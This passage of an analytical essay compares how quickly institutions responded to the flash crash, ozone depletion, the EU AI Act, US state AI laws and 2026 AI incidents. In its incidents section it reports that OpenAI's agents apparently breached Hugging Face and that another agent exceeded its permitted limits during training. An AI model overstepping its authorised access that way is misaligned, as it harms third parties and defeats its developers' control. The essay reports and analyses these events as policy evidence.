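The Montreal Protocol at first required only a freeze on CFCs in 1989 and a cut of half by the late 1990s. Governments soon tightened it, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so producers had little to gain by moving there, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Enforcement has been imperfect. Emissions of one CFC started rising again after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018,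 and emissions fell after China acted against illegal producers.

The response to CFCs took thirteen years, far longer than 35 days. It was late, but not too late, because the amount of CFCs in the air only roughly doubled in that time, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Something that doubled every year would have grown to about 8,000 times its original amount over the same period.

### The European Union's AI Act

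The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It contained no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

EU governments approved a clause on general-purpose systems for the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they had been drafting it for some months. The European Parliament wrote a much fuller version the following June. The EU adopted the final law in May 2024, 37 months after the proposal. Lawmakers changed the law partway through to cover a technology they had not had in mind when they started, and still finished it faster than the EU's general data-protection law, which took 51 months.

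The slow part of the EU's AI Act has been its implementation. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for violating those duties until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared and three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and the European standards bodies were late in producing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties now begin in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that already have their own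 safety rules, they begin in August 2028, which is 12 months later than planned and 87 months after the Act was first proposed.

Pedersen counts this delay as a sign of breakdown, with some justification. The EU missed a deadline it had set itself, which is one of the fairest tests of whether a response comes in time, and companies spent eight months unsure which date would apply. But postponing a duty that nobody yet knows how to meet makes some sense, and the EU decided to do so before the old deadline passed.

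The EU moved faster on another part of the same package. After a scandal in January over pictures made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, it added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Nearly everyone condemned the pictures, and the ban did not have to wait for new technical standards.

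### Washington against the states

President Biden obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023. His executive order of 30 October, issued 11 months after ChatGPT's release, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This was probably the first binding rule anywhere on the most powerful general-purpose models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

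States then began to write their own laws. Congress has refused to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump has tried other ways. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the sequence:

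- *11 December 2025.* An executive order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones.
- *20 March 2026.* The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- *1 July 2026.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sought comments on its claim that some state laws already conflict with federal ones.

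None of these is an act of Congress, and the biggest states kept legislating. California's governor vetoed a first safety bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one a year later. That law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report. Illinois has gone further and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

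California could enforce its rules seven months before the Commission could enforce the EU's, although its legislature started work almost three years later. California's law is much narrower, and its legislators could learn from the European debate. Still, this timing fits poorly with the idea that legislatures can no longer keep up.

Federal pressure worked elsewhere. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader. Fiefia now plans to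 bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Congress may settle the dispute in 2027. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California and the Utah bill also use. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November the bill's Democratic co-author proposed that federal law set only a minimum, which would let stricter state rules stand.

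Her party had won both houses of Congress earlier that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdiction, were lobbying against a special House panel on AI. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus meant to respond rapidly when an AI system fails.

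The federal government and the states have repeatedly worked against each other on AI regulation, and a company planning a safety programme in 2024 could not have predicted which rules would survive. Americans disagree about whether to regulate AI and who should do it, and their constitution gives several bodies a say. This is a different problem from having too little time to think, although the two may look the same to a company or to someone harmed by AI.

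### Two incidents in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows who reacts first when something goes wrong. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The later dates, counted from 11 July, were:

| Day | Date | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 9 | 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them |
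| 38 | 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 46 | 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports |
| 80 | 29 September | Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 81 | 30 September | An FTC official confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies |

The companies noticed and contained the problem within days. The outside investigators also worked quickly, reporting in a third of the time regulators had needed for the flash crash. But METR described its own investigation as brief, and the investigators had no power to order anything.

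OpenAI's first measures do not seem to have been enough. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another of its agents went beyond its permitted limits during training. OpenAI stopped that run and within five days announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It has also shelved the public release of the next version. The second reaction was faster and broader than the first, which suggests the company had learned something, but the problem had come back within ten weeks.

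The federal inquiry may not have been a reaction to the breaches. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts connects it with the summer's wave of breaches and expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But according to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach. No binding federal rule had followed by early December. Under the two-year test proposed earlier for Pedersen's claim, the American government has until July 2028 to react.

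The other incident, which involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, went much worse at the first stage. The breach occurred in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September, so roughly three months passed before its own response time began.

The new American laws would have been of limited help. They require companies to report to state offices in California or New York, not to a foreign government. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. This gap looks fairly easy to close, since lawmakers don't have to predict where AI is heading to require companies to tell victims promptly.

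### The White House accord

In a one-page accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company promised four layers of control: technical checks on their models during training and use, an internal team to see that these checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

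On 26 September Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. These remarks do not strictly contradict the accord, because a company can hire an auditor without slowing down, but they conflict with the proposals to pace AI that several of the signatories' own leaders supported.

Competition law is another obstacle. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. A court could in principle punish companies for cooperation that the White House had encouraged.

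On 4 October the administration followed up, with Trump announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the executive branch to use it. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting in mid-October, members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

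On 3 December officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee review the results.

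Those dates make the accord easier to judge than most voluntary promises, including the ones Biden collected in 2023. In January anyone will be able to ask which companies have hired an auditor. It will take longer to find out whether the auditors have enough access and whether their objections have any effect.

### The US–China dialogue

The agreement between Washington and Beijing came together quickly at first. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, American officials made the proposal to their Chinese counterparts in New York on 20 September. They kept the dispute over chip exports out of the talks. Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

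The US and Chinese governments described their agreement in slightly different words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The statements otherwise match closely, with both governments promising talks about risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange by the end of November.

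Progress since then is less clear. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and its scope was still unclear.

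That was eight weeks after the announcement. The Cold War hotline, a teleprinter link, started work about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so the AI channel isn't late by that standard. But the hotline had a simple purpose, while for AI the two governments still have to settle which incidents count, who reports them and how soon.

By the American account, both leaders at the Shenzhen meeting also wanted people to be involved in any major military action. Bessent announced this the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In China's official summary, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, which is similar but much more general.

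Trump also sent mixed signals in Shenzhen. In public he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same days in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have been opposing international rules and supporting national ones, but Chinese officials would have had to guess at the American position.

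The larger conflict is over chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

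The two leaders still discussed AI safety despite the dispute, just as Washington and Moscow negotiated about nuclear weapons while building more of them. An agreement to share warnings was the first they could reach, probably because it does not require either side to give up the race. For the same reason, it would do little to slow the race.

### The cases side by side

Every time in the table is measured from the date in the first column. Four rows start in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A rule counts as "enforceable" from the date it first had practical effect.

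| Case and start | Noticed | First decision | Binding rule adopted | Enforceable | What other bodies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | minutes | same day | 35 days | 41 days | supported it |
| Ozone, June 1974 | 11 years until the ozone hole | 1 year | 13 years | 15 years | joined and tightened it |
| EU, high-risk uses, April 2021 | before the start | the proposal itself | 37 months | 79 to 87 months | the EU itself postponed it |
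| EU, general-purpose models, November 2022 | at once | 6 days | 18 months | 44 months | left it in place |
| US executive order, November 2022 | at once | 8 months | 11 months | 14 months | the next president revoked it |
| California, November 2022 | at once | 22 months (a veto) | 34 months | 37 months | White House opposed such laws; still in force |
| New York, November 2022 | at once | 30 months | 37 months | 49 months | White House opposed such laws; not yet in force |
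| Hugging Face, July 2026 | within 5 days | 9 days | none yet | none yet | voluntary accord and an inquiry |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | about 3 months | not known | not known | not known | not known |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | not applicable | 5 days | none yet | none yet | both governments back it; details unsettled |

The American executive order supports the claim of incoherence most clearly. It was the quickest binding rule on powerful AI, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Federal pressure on Colorado and Utah is similar evidence, because one government's measure undid or prevented another's. The Medicare case supports the claim in a different way, since the government concerned did not correctly understand what was happening for about three months. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules is weaker support, because the EU missed its own deadline but still has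 a law and a new date.

On the other side, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law are both in force and require broadly similar things. The responses to the flash crash and the damage to the ozone layer are evidence against any general claim that institutions can't handle fast machines or act together across the world. OpenAI contained its agents soon after tracing the breach to them, although the repeat in September makes that case less reassuring. Nobody has used the accord or the US–China channel yet, so they aren't evidence for either side.

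None of the cases that support incoherence closely resembles the breakdown Pedersen describes, in which surprises come faster than people can process them. Trump knew what he was revoking, and the White House knew what it disliked about Utah's bill. The Australian government had no information, rather than too much. A cancelled measure fails to protect people whatever the reason, but the reason affects what to expect next. If elections and disputes over power cause these failures, the failures won't necessarily get worse as AI speeds up.

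A table of ten chosen cases cannot show whether institutions are getting slower or less consistent. The flash crash and the Montreal Protocol are famous partly because the response worked, while the 2026 incidents were included because they went wrong. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing. The response times also depend on the chosen starting dates. Counting from the discovery of the ozone hole reduces the Montreal Protocol's 13 years to 28 months, and counting from GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, raises the EU's 44 months to about six years.

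The newest cases are also biased because slow responses haven't had time to finish. Any step completed by December in response to an event in July 2026 took no more than five months, and every slower step appears as "none yet". Counting only the finished steps would therefore make institutions seem to be speeding up, while counting the gaps would make them seem to be failing.
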